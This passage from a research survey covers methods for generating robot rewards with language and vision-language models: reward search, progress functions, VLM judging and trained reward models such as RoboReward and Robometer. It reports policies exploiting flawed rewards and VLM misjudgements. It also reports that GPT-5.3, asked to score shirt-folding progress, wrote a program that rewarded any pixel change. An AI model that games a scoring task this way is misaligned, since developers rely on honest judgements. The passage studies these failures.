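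These headline figures measure only the shaping, because people supplied the fitness function for every task. For the drawer, this function is a single line that checks whether $q$ exceeds 0.39. If the fitness function is poor, the search optimises for the wrong thing. The fitness function for the kettle task checks only whether the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket. Starting from the expert's reward, Eureka raised the success rate on this task from 11% to 91%, but that figure doesn't measure whether any water goes into the bucket.

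Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not capture what people want, and that many open-ended tasks don't have one. They therefore also let a person watch the trained policy and type comments, which replace the automatic summary. They used these comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, and a large majority of 20 users preferred its movement to that of the best policy from the automatic search, although it ran a bit slower. This method needs no fitness function, but a person has to watch the policy in every round.

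### Using more of the search history

Eureka discards all but the best reward in each round, including weaker ones that might have led somewhere better. RF-Agent, the system that Gao and colleagues built, keeps every reward in a tree along with its score and training summary. To decide which reward to develop further, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

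$$\frac{Q-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}}+v\right)$$

$Q$ reflects how well a reward and its descendants have scored. The square root term, where $N$ counts visits, favours branches that the search has rarely visited. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert-level policy, which helps early on when almost every candidate scores zero. The weight $\lambda$ falls during the search, shifting the focus from exploring to refining what already works. The language model can then change the reward's terms, adjust its weights, draw on high-scoring rewards or the sequence of changes that led to it, or write a deliberately different reward.

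Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven tasks, with 80 candidates each. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 1.70 and Eureka's was 0.63. With the larger GPT-4o, the averages were 2.68 and 2.00. Much of the gap with each model comes from the drawer task. The expert's reward scored only 0.11 there, so RF-Agent's 0.79 with GPT-4o became 10.7 after normalisation, and they did not cap this score. Without that task, the averages are about 1.25 and 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini, and 1.34 and 1.19 with GPT-4o. RF-Agent's tree search still helped, but switching Eureka from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o helped nearly as much.

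The difference was clearer on ten two-handed tasks with GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates. Eureka achieved less than half of the expert reward's success rate on placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the expert on these tasks.

### Writing a progress function instead

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search altogether. Their system, PRM4RL, calls the language model once. The model splits the task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and writes a function that determines the current subtask from the simulator state. It also writes a progress function $\Phi$, which usually adds the number of completed subtasks to the fraction of the current one. The reward is

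$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]$$

where $b$ is a bonus for meeting the environment's success condition. The first two terms are the potential-based shaping described earlier, so mistakes in $\Phi$ can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. The policy also receives the name of the current subtask as an input.

Zhang and colleagues' printed example of $\Phi$, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal, contains such mistakes. Progress in reaching for the object stays at zero until the object moves, because the code divides the distance to the object by the distance to the object's starting position, and these are equal until then. Progress in grasping depends on the height of the hand, not the object. $\Phi$ is therefore about 1.7 when the empty gripper is 30 centimetres above the object and only about 1.1 when the gripper is at the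 object. An agent that received $\Phi$ directly as its reward could get more reward by hovering above the object than by reaching it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using progress directly as the reward. Success rose and then fell, even though the reward kept increasing. With shaping, PRM4RL reached nearly 100% success on two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. Those methods included Text2Reward but not Eureka, so the results do not show whether one call with shaping can replace a search.

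### Judging the policy from video

Fitness functions usually check the result of an episode, not how the agent achieved it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, keeping contact with it and pushing it to a goal. With Eureka's reward, the package reached the goal in 95% of episodes, but the humanoid threw it there. Eureka's summary contained only numbers, so GPT-5, the model in this experiment, could not detect the throwing.

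In Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 examines images of the policy from three episodes per candidate, scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what went wrong. The search keeps the candidate with the highest average score, and GPT-5 then revises the most problematic subtask and the reward. An earlier system for Minecraft, Auto MC-Reward, also used a language model to look for the causes of failure in recorded episodes.

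In one round of the package task, the humanoid pushed with its torso instead of its hands. GPT-5 responded by multiplying the reward for moving the package forward by $\min(c_{\text{left}},c_{\text{right}})$, where each $c$ is a contact score for one hand. The humanoid now earns this reward only if both hands score well. But the code calculates these scores from the hands' positions without checking for contact, so hands held just behind the package would also score well.

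Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own checks. For alignment with the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the policies:

| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 robot-arm tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 12 robot-arm tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 |

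On the humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent was rated better at following instructions than Eureka but succeeded less often. The basketball task casts doubt on these alignment ratings, because Reward Design Agent's policies never succeeded yet received a perfect rating, while Eureka's succeeded in 33% of episodes and received 0.50. The ratings may also favour Reward Design Agent because they come from a model made by the same company as the one that guided its search.

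*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) combines video feedback with a tree of past experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches each trained policy and describes how its behaviour differs from the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposes which earlier reward to revisit and what to change, criticises the proposal, and writes the final plan, taking a separate role for each step. At the end, ROOT compares the recorded descriptions and selects the policy that seems to match the request best, without using a fitness score.

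Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven movement tasks, most of which asked for a specific gait, such as a four-legged robot trotting or cantering. Three other VLMs rated the results from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, Language to Rewards 3.56 and Eureka 3.16. ROOT also did better than Eureka on all seven tasks when measured in the simulator, with an accuracy score for cantering of 70.5% compared with Eureka's 0.8%. Removing the search history cut ROOT's average accuracy on three tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%.

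Human raters favored ROOT less strongly than the VLMs did, preferring it to the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task and excluding ties. The VLM ratings also often differed from the simulator's measurements. For trotting, the VLMs rated Language to Rewards 4.61 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was 9.8%, and rated a method called LAPP 3.94, although its accuracy was 0%. The accuracy score multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so one serious fault can bring it close to zero. Even so, a VLM that rates such a policy highly is a poor substitute for a fitness function.

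### What people still have to define

Some of the newer systems no longer use a fitness function to choose between rewards, but people still have to define parts of the task:

| System | How it chooses the best reward | What people still write |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Fitness function | The fitness function |
| RF-Agent | Fitness function | The fitness function |
| PRM4RL | It writes only one | The success condition that triggers the bonus |
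| Reward Design Agent | Subtask scores from a VLM | The success condition, which GPT-5 sees and builds into the reward |
| ROOT | Descriptions of behaviour from a VLM | A detailed description of the movement and, for trotting and pacing, a list of required reward terms |

Reward Design Agent depends on the environment's success check more than its selection method suggests. Its prompts include that check and the policy's success rate, and they instruct GPT-5 to add a large reward when the check passes. For plugging in a charger, the check requires the plug to be within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians of its final position, which a VLM would struggle to judge from video.

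ROOT uses a VLM to choose among candidates and comes closest to working without a fitness function, but its prompts contain a lot of human knowledge about what a good gait involves. For trotting and pacing, every reward must include terms for the robot's orientation, its height, how long its feet stay in the air, the timing of its steps and the sideways spacing of its feet. The trotting instruction also specifies which legs should move together.

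Having a language model write the reward saves the most labour on tasks where success is easy to check but hard to achieve. It saves less where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily express it in code. Each new environment also needs its own variables and checks, unless a model writes the whole environment in code.

### Using the policies on physical robots

A reward that reads simulator state can still be useful for a physical robot, because the robot needs only the trained policy. Sadikoglu and colleagues trained a trotting policy in simulation with one of ROOT's rewards and ran it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training. The policy's only inputs were joint and motion-sensor readings, the speed command and its own previous action. During training, the researchers varied the simulated friction and the robot's weight so that the policy would tolerate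 differences between the simulator and the physical robot.

The ROOT policy, trained on a generated reward, was compared on a physical robot with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward, with seven or eight runs of each. The ROOT policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs, but the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving the diagonal legs at exactly the same time. This shows a generated reward can produce a usable gait on a physical robot, though the test covered only one selected policy on one robot.

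DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka, focused on transfer from simulation to real robots. Lee and colleagues credit it with showing that safety instructions in the prompt make generated rewards harder to exploit.

Trotting is a relatively easy case because the robot can measure most of what it needs from its own body. A policy that opens drawers must also find the handle, usually through a camera. The reward code cannot run in a real kitchen, so to keep learning there, a robot needs a reward from another source, such as camera images.

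## Asking a general vision-language model to score what the camera sees

In a real kitchen, the camera image may be the only evidence that a drawer is open. General vision-language models can interpret such images, so a developer can try using one without training it on robot rewards. The developer describes the task in words and has to find a question whose answer works as a reward. Since 2023, researchers have moved from measuring how well one image matches a sentence to asking whether a whole video shows the task completed.

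### Matching an image to a sentence

VLM-RM, which Rocamonde and colleagues published in 2023, uses CLIP, a type of model that turns images and sentences into vectors called embeddings. A picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding $x$ of the camera image and the embedding $g$ of the task description:

$$R=\frac{x\cdot g}{\|x\|\,\|g\|}$$

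A picture of a closed drawer already matches the words "an open drawer" fairly well, because both involve a drawer. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". With all embeddings scaled to length 1, $b$ for the baseline's embedding and $L$ for the line through $b$ and $g$, the corrected reward is

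$$R=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(x)+(1-\alpha)\,x-g\bigr\|^2$$

At $\alpha=0$ the reward equals the plain cosine similarity. At $\alpha=1$ it depends only on the image's position along the line between baseline and goal, so features unrelated to the difference between the two, such as the colour of the floor, no longer affect it. Values in between mix these two rewards.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to take eight poses, each described in one sentence. It reliably learned five, including kneeling and the splits, but not standing on one leg or crossing its arms. They first made the simulator's graphics more realistic, because CLIP had learned mostly from photographs. Poses suit this method because one image shows them completely, whereas an image of a gripper near a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the arm is opening or closing it.

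### Comparing images and shuffling frames

RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has a VLM choose which of two images is closer to the goal, and learns a score from these choices. VLM-PBRS later learned a score the same way, but RL-VLM-F uses the score directly as the reward. In tests on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth, it produced better policies than earlier methods such as CLIP similarity.

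Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues presented in 2024, prompts a VLM to estimate task progress directly. Given video frames in order, a VLM tends to output steadily rising percentages whatever the robot does. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, indicates which one came first, and prompts the VLM to give each frame a completion percentage. A program then puts the percentages back in order. The original tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on more than 300 real-robot tasks.

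GVL's results depended heavily on which vision-language model it used. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested GVL on successful episodes from 33 robot datasets and measured value-order correlation (VOC), which is 1 if predicted progress always rises with time. GVL's VOC was 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and about 0 with Molmo2-8B, another open model.

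### Reading the probability of "True"

Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers in the required format. TOPReward, their method, needs no written number. The prompt shows the video up to time $t$, states that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether this is true. The reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True":

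$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{frames }1\text{ to }t,\ \text{instruction})$$

If the probability rises from 10% to 90% as the drawer opens, the reward rises from about −2.3 to −0.1. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed more between successful and failed episodes than any other word's did. They also tried the probability of the instruction itself, which worked less well. They suspect objects in the video make their own names more likely, so an apple on the table would raise the score for "peel the apple" before the robot starts peeling it.

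On the 33 datasets, TOPReward raised Qwen3-VL-8B's VOC from 0.22 to 0.87. Chen and colleagues also annotated 497 successful episodes covering 113 tasks. On these, TOPReward reached a VOC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Robometer, a model trained specifically to give robot rewards. They also checked that the score depends on the instruction. For 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task.

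In a test on a physical arm, Chen and colleagues used increases in the score to set how strongly a policy imitated each step of 50 demonstrations per task. This did better than ordinary imitation on all six tasks. With ten trials per task, the partial-success score rose from 7 to 10 for putting a doll in a box and from 1 to 2.33 for stacking two cubes. The demonstrations were mostly good, so the test gives little evidence of how well the reward would work for a policy that often fails.

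### Why TOPReward scored only 0.13 in another evaluation

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, also tested TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured a Kendall's tau of only 0.13, which without ties would mean that about 56% of pairs were in the right order. Robometer reached 0.64. The two teams used the same model, but they measured different things on different recordings:

| | Chen and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
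|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Episodes | Successful ones only | Failed, clumsy and successful ones |
| What Kendall's tau compares | Moments within one episode | Final scores of different episodes of the same task |
| Kendall's tau | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| VOC on successful episodes | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Most of the contradiction arises because the metrics measure different things. A score can rise steadily during every successful episode and still end just as high after a failure. Chen and colleagues also rescale their progress curves so that each episode's lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A failed episode whose score peaks at the end would also finish at 1, so the rescaled scores can't be compared across episodes.

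The metric does not explain everything, because VOC on successful episodes also fell from 0.94 to 0.40. One possible cause is the prompt's format. Chat models normally receive text wrapped in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Chen and colleagues leave this template out, and adding it cut Qwen3-VL-8B's average VOC on three of their datasets from 0.95 to 0.50. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) later measured a VOC of 0.80 for TOPReward on the test set where Liang and colleagues had measured 0.40. The method's results therefore vary a lot with its setup.

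TOPReward has compared episodes poorly in other tests too. Memmel and colleagues measured a tau of 0.24 on their new benchmark. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, found that TOPReward gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task less often than chance.

Chen and colleagues report strong success detection, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 150 successes and 129 failures, but they used a different score from the basic TOPReward score. It measures how much the gap between "True" and "False" grows during the episode and adds the answer to a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. It also standardises both parts over all the test episodes, which a robot judging its first attempt could not do. The result shows that Qwen3-VL-8B can help separate successes from failures, but not that the basic score can.

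TOPReward also cannot use the field's best models. It needs token probabilities, which Gemini 3 no longer provides, and many proprietary services force the chat template on every prompt.

### How Demo2Reward rewrites the question

A policy trained on a VLM's scores can learn to exploit the VLM's errors. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* with a simulated arm that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, Qwen3-VL-8B received the video so far and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy earned more reward as training went on but never completed the task. It had learned to reach situations that the VLM misclassified as success, often while the arm was still picking up the nut.

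On the demonstration videos, the VLM accepted 5.3% of the moments when the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of the moments when the nut was on the peg. In the notation used earlier, $t-f$ was about −0.05. At these rates, a policy that always failed would collect about nine times as much reward as one that always succeeded.

Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward to correct such mistakes before training starts. It leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites the instruction:

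1. People or a scripted controller provide a few successful demonstrations, usually three in simulation and ten on the physical robot. Each time step carries a label for whether the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration of $T$ steps into $T$ clips, all starting at the beginning and each one step longer than the last. Most clips end before the task is done, so they serve as examples of failure.
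3. The VLM judges every clip using the current instruction.
4. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives the instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the first VLM misjudged. It explains what went wrong and writes a new instruction.
5. The program tests the new instruction on the clips and keeps it only if it scores higher.

Each run repeats the last three steps 100 times. The score for an instruction $p$ is

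$$\mathrm{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Avoiding false positives therefore counts 100 times as much as recognising successes. This weighting has an obvious loophole, since an instruction that makes the VLM reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that finds such an instruction rarely gets away from it, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

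| Task | False positives, before → after | Successes recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Putting a can in a container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The new instruction for the can requires it to be fully seated in a compartment, with the gripper motionless and no longer touching it. Others are stranger, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM identifies it as red, and one for closing a box that requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table.

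Gumbsch and colleagues then trained policies with a single reward at the end of each episode. On four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40%, and on one task it came close to a policy trained on the simulator's true rewards. Rewards from RoboReward, a VLM trained on robot episodes, did not lead to meaningful success on these tasks. They also trained a physical arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate with Demo2Reward was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about as high as with a hand-written check of the gripper's position.

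Demo2Reward measured the zero false-positive rates on the same clips it used to choose the instructions, so new episodes may produce more errors. The clips also come only from successful demonstrations, which include many unfinished attempts but no wrong-object failures and no drawers that the arm opened and knocked shut again. The search therefore does not select for instructions that guard against these failures. Removing early false positives did improve the policies, but a policy that explores more widely could still exploit other mistakes.

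### How the newest models score

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes but are still biased toward reporting success. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change in the pixels from one frame to the next.

Describe & Assess (D&A) withholds the instruction from the model until it has described the frames. The first call lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones, and the second describes each frame. The third receives only this description and the instruction, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each frame against that. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on Robometer's test set, these steps raised Kendall's tau from 0.49 to 0.63. Without the list of objects, tau fell to 0.46 because the descriptions left out details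 that mattered for the task.

Memmel and colleagues compared several methods on RoboRewardBench, a set of robot videos with scores from 1 to 5, and on D&A-Bench, their own set of 54 recordings that includes tasks such as pouring exactly 16 grams of coffee beans:

| Model and method | Mean absolute error on RoboRewardBench (lower is better) | Kendall's tau on D&A-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
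| GPT-6 Astra with D&A | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, asked directly | 0.63 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash with D&A | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Robometer, trained on robot rewards | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| RoboReward-4B, trained on robot rewards | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with GVL | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-VL 8B with TOPReward | 1.80 | 0.24 |

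General models now match or beat reward models trained specifically for robots on both RoboRewardBench and Robometer's test set. D&A clearly helps Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-6 Astra with D&A only ties the older GPT-5.5 on RoboRewardBench. On Robometer's test set, Gemini 4 Argon reached a tau of 0.73 and GPT-6 Astra 0.71, ahead of Robometer's 0.65. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Gemini 4 Argon on that test set, since D&A improved the model's results on D&A-Bench but not on Robometer's test set.

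D&A with Gemini 3 Flash also trained a physical arm to put fruit in a bowl. The starting policy kept grabbing an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded in 10% of attempts. D&A gave these failures no reward, and success reached 100% after about 90 minutes. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and the policy trained with it succeeded in 5% of attempts.

*RoboGrade* (2026) tests how accurately models judge the quality of a robot's work, not only whether it finished. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate judge, matching the reference grade exactly on 58% of clips. It correctly classified over 93% of the clips without harm or retries, but only 34% of those with severe harm and 34% of those with three or more retries. A reward based on its judgements could therefore fail to penalise a robot that opens a drawer but damages the cabinet.

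Google also develops models specifically for robot reasoning. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 significantly outperformed its predecessor and Gemini 3.0 Flash at tasks including success detection. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the next version follows live video to track its progress and decide when to move to the next step. Both claims are Google's own, and neither model was among the 27 evaluators that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested.

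### Where current models still fail as judges

Accurate scores for whole episodes don't guarantee useful feedback during them. Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies and marked when each task advanced or lost ground, for example because the robot dropped an object. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was good at judging the end result. Its highest final score picked the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for random choice. But it missed most setbacks, as did the other leading models:

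| Model and question | Share of real setbacks it caught | Share of reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two images | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two images | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, two images | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, whole sequence | 20% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with GVL | 42% | 17% |

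Showing the model the whole sequence in order produces far fewer false alarms but misses more setbacks. GVL's shuffling, which was meant to stop models from giving steadily rising scores by default, catches slightly more setbacks than comparing two images but produces many more false alarms. Both errors matter when a policy learns from every change in progress, because it is penalized for good actions after a false alarm and not for bad ones when a setback is missed.

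General models detected dropped objects much more often than objects placed in the wrong location. A drop looks like a failure in any task, but a neat placement in the wrong box looks like progress unless the model compares the placement with the instruction.

An outcome reward does not require scoring every moment, but it needs a reliable yes-or-no judgment of success. *OSCAR* (2026) tested the older GPT-5 on 50 successful and 50 failed real-robot clips, and the model accepted 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures. At those rates, if a policy succeeded in 5% of episodes, only about a quarter of the rewarded episodes would be real successes. The newer models score better on graded tests, but those tests do not measure the false-positive rate at the threshold a developer would use. In one D&A example, the robot poured 14.8 grams of coffee beans instead of 16. The model correctly described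 the mistake but still gave 92% progress, so a developer who counted everything above 90% as success would have rewarded the episode.

A better model also cannot judge what the camera doesn't show. More than a third of the single-camera views that Liang, Lin and colleagues collected gave only partial or insufficient evidence of whether the task was done. None of the 27 evaluators could report this, and most of those that compared two images still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task. Extra cameras helped some specialised reward models that accept several views separately. With three cameras, these models did better from a poor main view than from a good view alone.

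## Training a reward model on robot video

General models still miss most setbacks in robot videos, so several groups have trained reward models specifically to score these videos. Each group starts with a general VLM and trains it further on robot videos paired with instructions and scores.

The main obstacle is that robot video datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, consists of demonstrations that people recorded for imitation learning, so the robot nearly always succeeds. A model trained only on successes can reach a low training error by giving every video the maximum score. In reinforcement learning, it would have to score videos of a policy that mostly fails.

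### Making failures out of successes

The easiest way to create a failure example is to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of an arm opening the middle drawer becomes a failure when paired with the instruction "open the top drawer". Robometer takes the new instruction from another episode and sets progress to zero. RoboReward writes new instructions that the video satisfies only partly or not at all. When a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. Lee and colleagues call this "inverse-HER" because hindsight experience replay (HER), an older technique, turns failures into successes by replacing the goal with whatever the agent achieved.

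Changing the instruction makes the model use it, but the video still shows a robot moving competently, without slipping off the handle or stopping halfway.

Cutting a video short produces an unfinished attempt. For example, if the video ends when the drawer is a third of the way out, the original instruction is only partly fulfilled. Some videos labelled as unfinished in this way will be labelled wrongly, because people often keep recording after the task is done, and a video with its last second removed may still show a success. Liang and colleagues therefore checked ten episodes from each of their data sources to find where the task ended. Chen (2026) adds in *RoboJev* that a shortened video may still satisfy a short instruction.

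Playing part of a video backwards shows a robot losing progress, which neither method does. The drawer slides shut again while the progress labels fall. But Wang and colleagues warn that reversed video can be physically implausible and may not capture how real mistakes and recoveries happen. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot gently lowering the cup, whereas a cup that slips falls fast and may roll away.

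Simulators allow a more realistic method. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) interrupts simulated demonstrations with random actions, then either stops there or guides the robot back to the demonstration. The physics engine computes the effects of the random actions, and the simulator state provides the progress labels.

### RoboReward's five levels

Lee and colleagues released RoboReward in January 2026. It consists of a dataset and two reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that score the end of an episode from 1 to 5:

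| Score | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| 1, no success | No change relevant to the instruction |
| 2, minimal progress | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3, partial completion | Good progress, but the robot missed a major requirement or several requirements |
| 4, near completion | The right place and intent, but the robot missed one minor requirement |
| 5, perfect completion | The robot met every requirement |

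The training data includes up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, each given a score of 5. It also includes RoboArena, a collection of policy tests on one type of robot arm, in which people had already scored real successes and failures.

To write the new instructions, GPT-5 mini first described each video and planned four ways it could fall short, each closer to success than the last. Qwen3, a small language model, wrote an instruction for each. GPT-5 mini then checked the instructions against the video and rejected any set that didn't fit. This process takes too long to use during reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues ran it once to label training data for models that answer in a single step.

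The final dataset has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples, and the three sets share no task descriptions. One checker reviewed each test example and discarded it if the score didn't fit the video. This removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove hard cases. The checkers also saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which could have influenced their decisions.

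On the test set, RoboRewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model had a mean absolute error of 0.665, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an older version of Google's robot-reasoning model, came eleventh with 0.906. As shown earlier, the best general models have since scored better than RoboReward on this test.

These figures are averages over 23 groups of recordings, of which only RoboArena contains real failures. On RoboArena, training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error from 0.847 to 0.768, a smaller drop than the overall one from 0.892 to 0.665. GPT-5 mini, which had helped label the synthetic failures, had an error of 0.862 on RoboArena, slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter model before training.

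Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model on parts of the data to see what the synthetic failures contributed:

| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original VLM) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

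Training without synthetic failures made the model worse on the benchmark as a whole, probably because it learned to give high scores to anything that looked like a demonstration. But adding synthetic failures made almost no difference on RoboArena's real failures. The improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 therefore mostly shows that a model trained on synthetic failures recognises more failures of the same kind. RoboArena's failures all come from one type of robot, so they could not replace the synthetic ones.

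### RoboReward on a physical robot

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a WidowX robot arm on two tasks that were not in its training data: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. The starting policy was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves such a policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. The robot received one reward at the end of each episode. They compared three sources of reward over 6,000 steps of training:

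| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the drawer task, RoboReward and a person differ by only two trials, which could easily be chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is eight trials, which is harder to explain by chance.

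Gemini made basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video in which the gripper missed the handle, it wrote that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have described what usually happens in such a video.

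### Robometer and unscored failures

Liang and colleagues presented Robometer, the reward model that learns partly from comparisons, at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Its dataset, RBM-1M, contains over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, some of them simulated, along with videos of people. Many of the failed episodes come from policies that ran automatically.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

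$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress loss applies to each frame of a demonstration. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and the loss is small if they match a label based on elapsed time. The success loss trains a separate output that should be 0 until the task is finished and 1 at the end. When the model is in use, this output determines when an episode stops.

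For the preference loss, the model estimates from two videos the probability $P$ that the first carries out the instruction better. The loss is $-\log P$ if the first is better and $-\log(1-P)$ if the second is. Because this only requires knowing which video is better, a failure without a score can be useful when paired with a success at the same task. Other pairs combine a video that fits the instruction with one that doesn't, or a normal video with a partly reversed copy.

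Liang and colleagues measured what the comparisons and the failed episodes contributed. The table shows Kendall's tau for ranking failed, clumsy and successful attempts at the same task. They trained separate models on a smaller dataset for LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks.

| Training | Tau in unfamiliar real scenes | Success score minus failure score in those scenes | Tau on LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
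| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed episodes | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed episodes | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The comparisons helped even without any real failures. They helped more than the failures did in the unfamiliar scenes, but less on LIBERO-90. In the unfamiliar scenes, all three versions tracked progress within successful episodes about equally well, with value-order correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the success loss.

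Robometer depends on the general VLM it starts from. A smaller network without that pretraining reached a tau of 0.01, no better than chance. The size of the dataset also matters. Robometer's tau was 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when they trained it on their own. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model reached 0.50.

### Robometer on a physical robot

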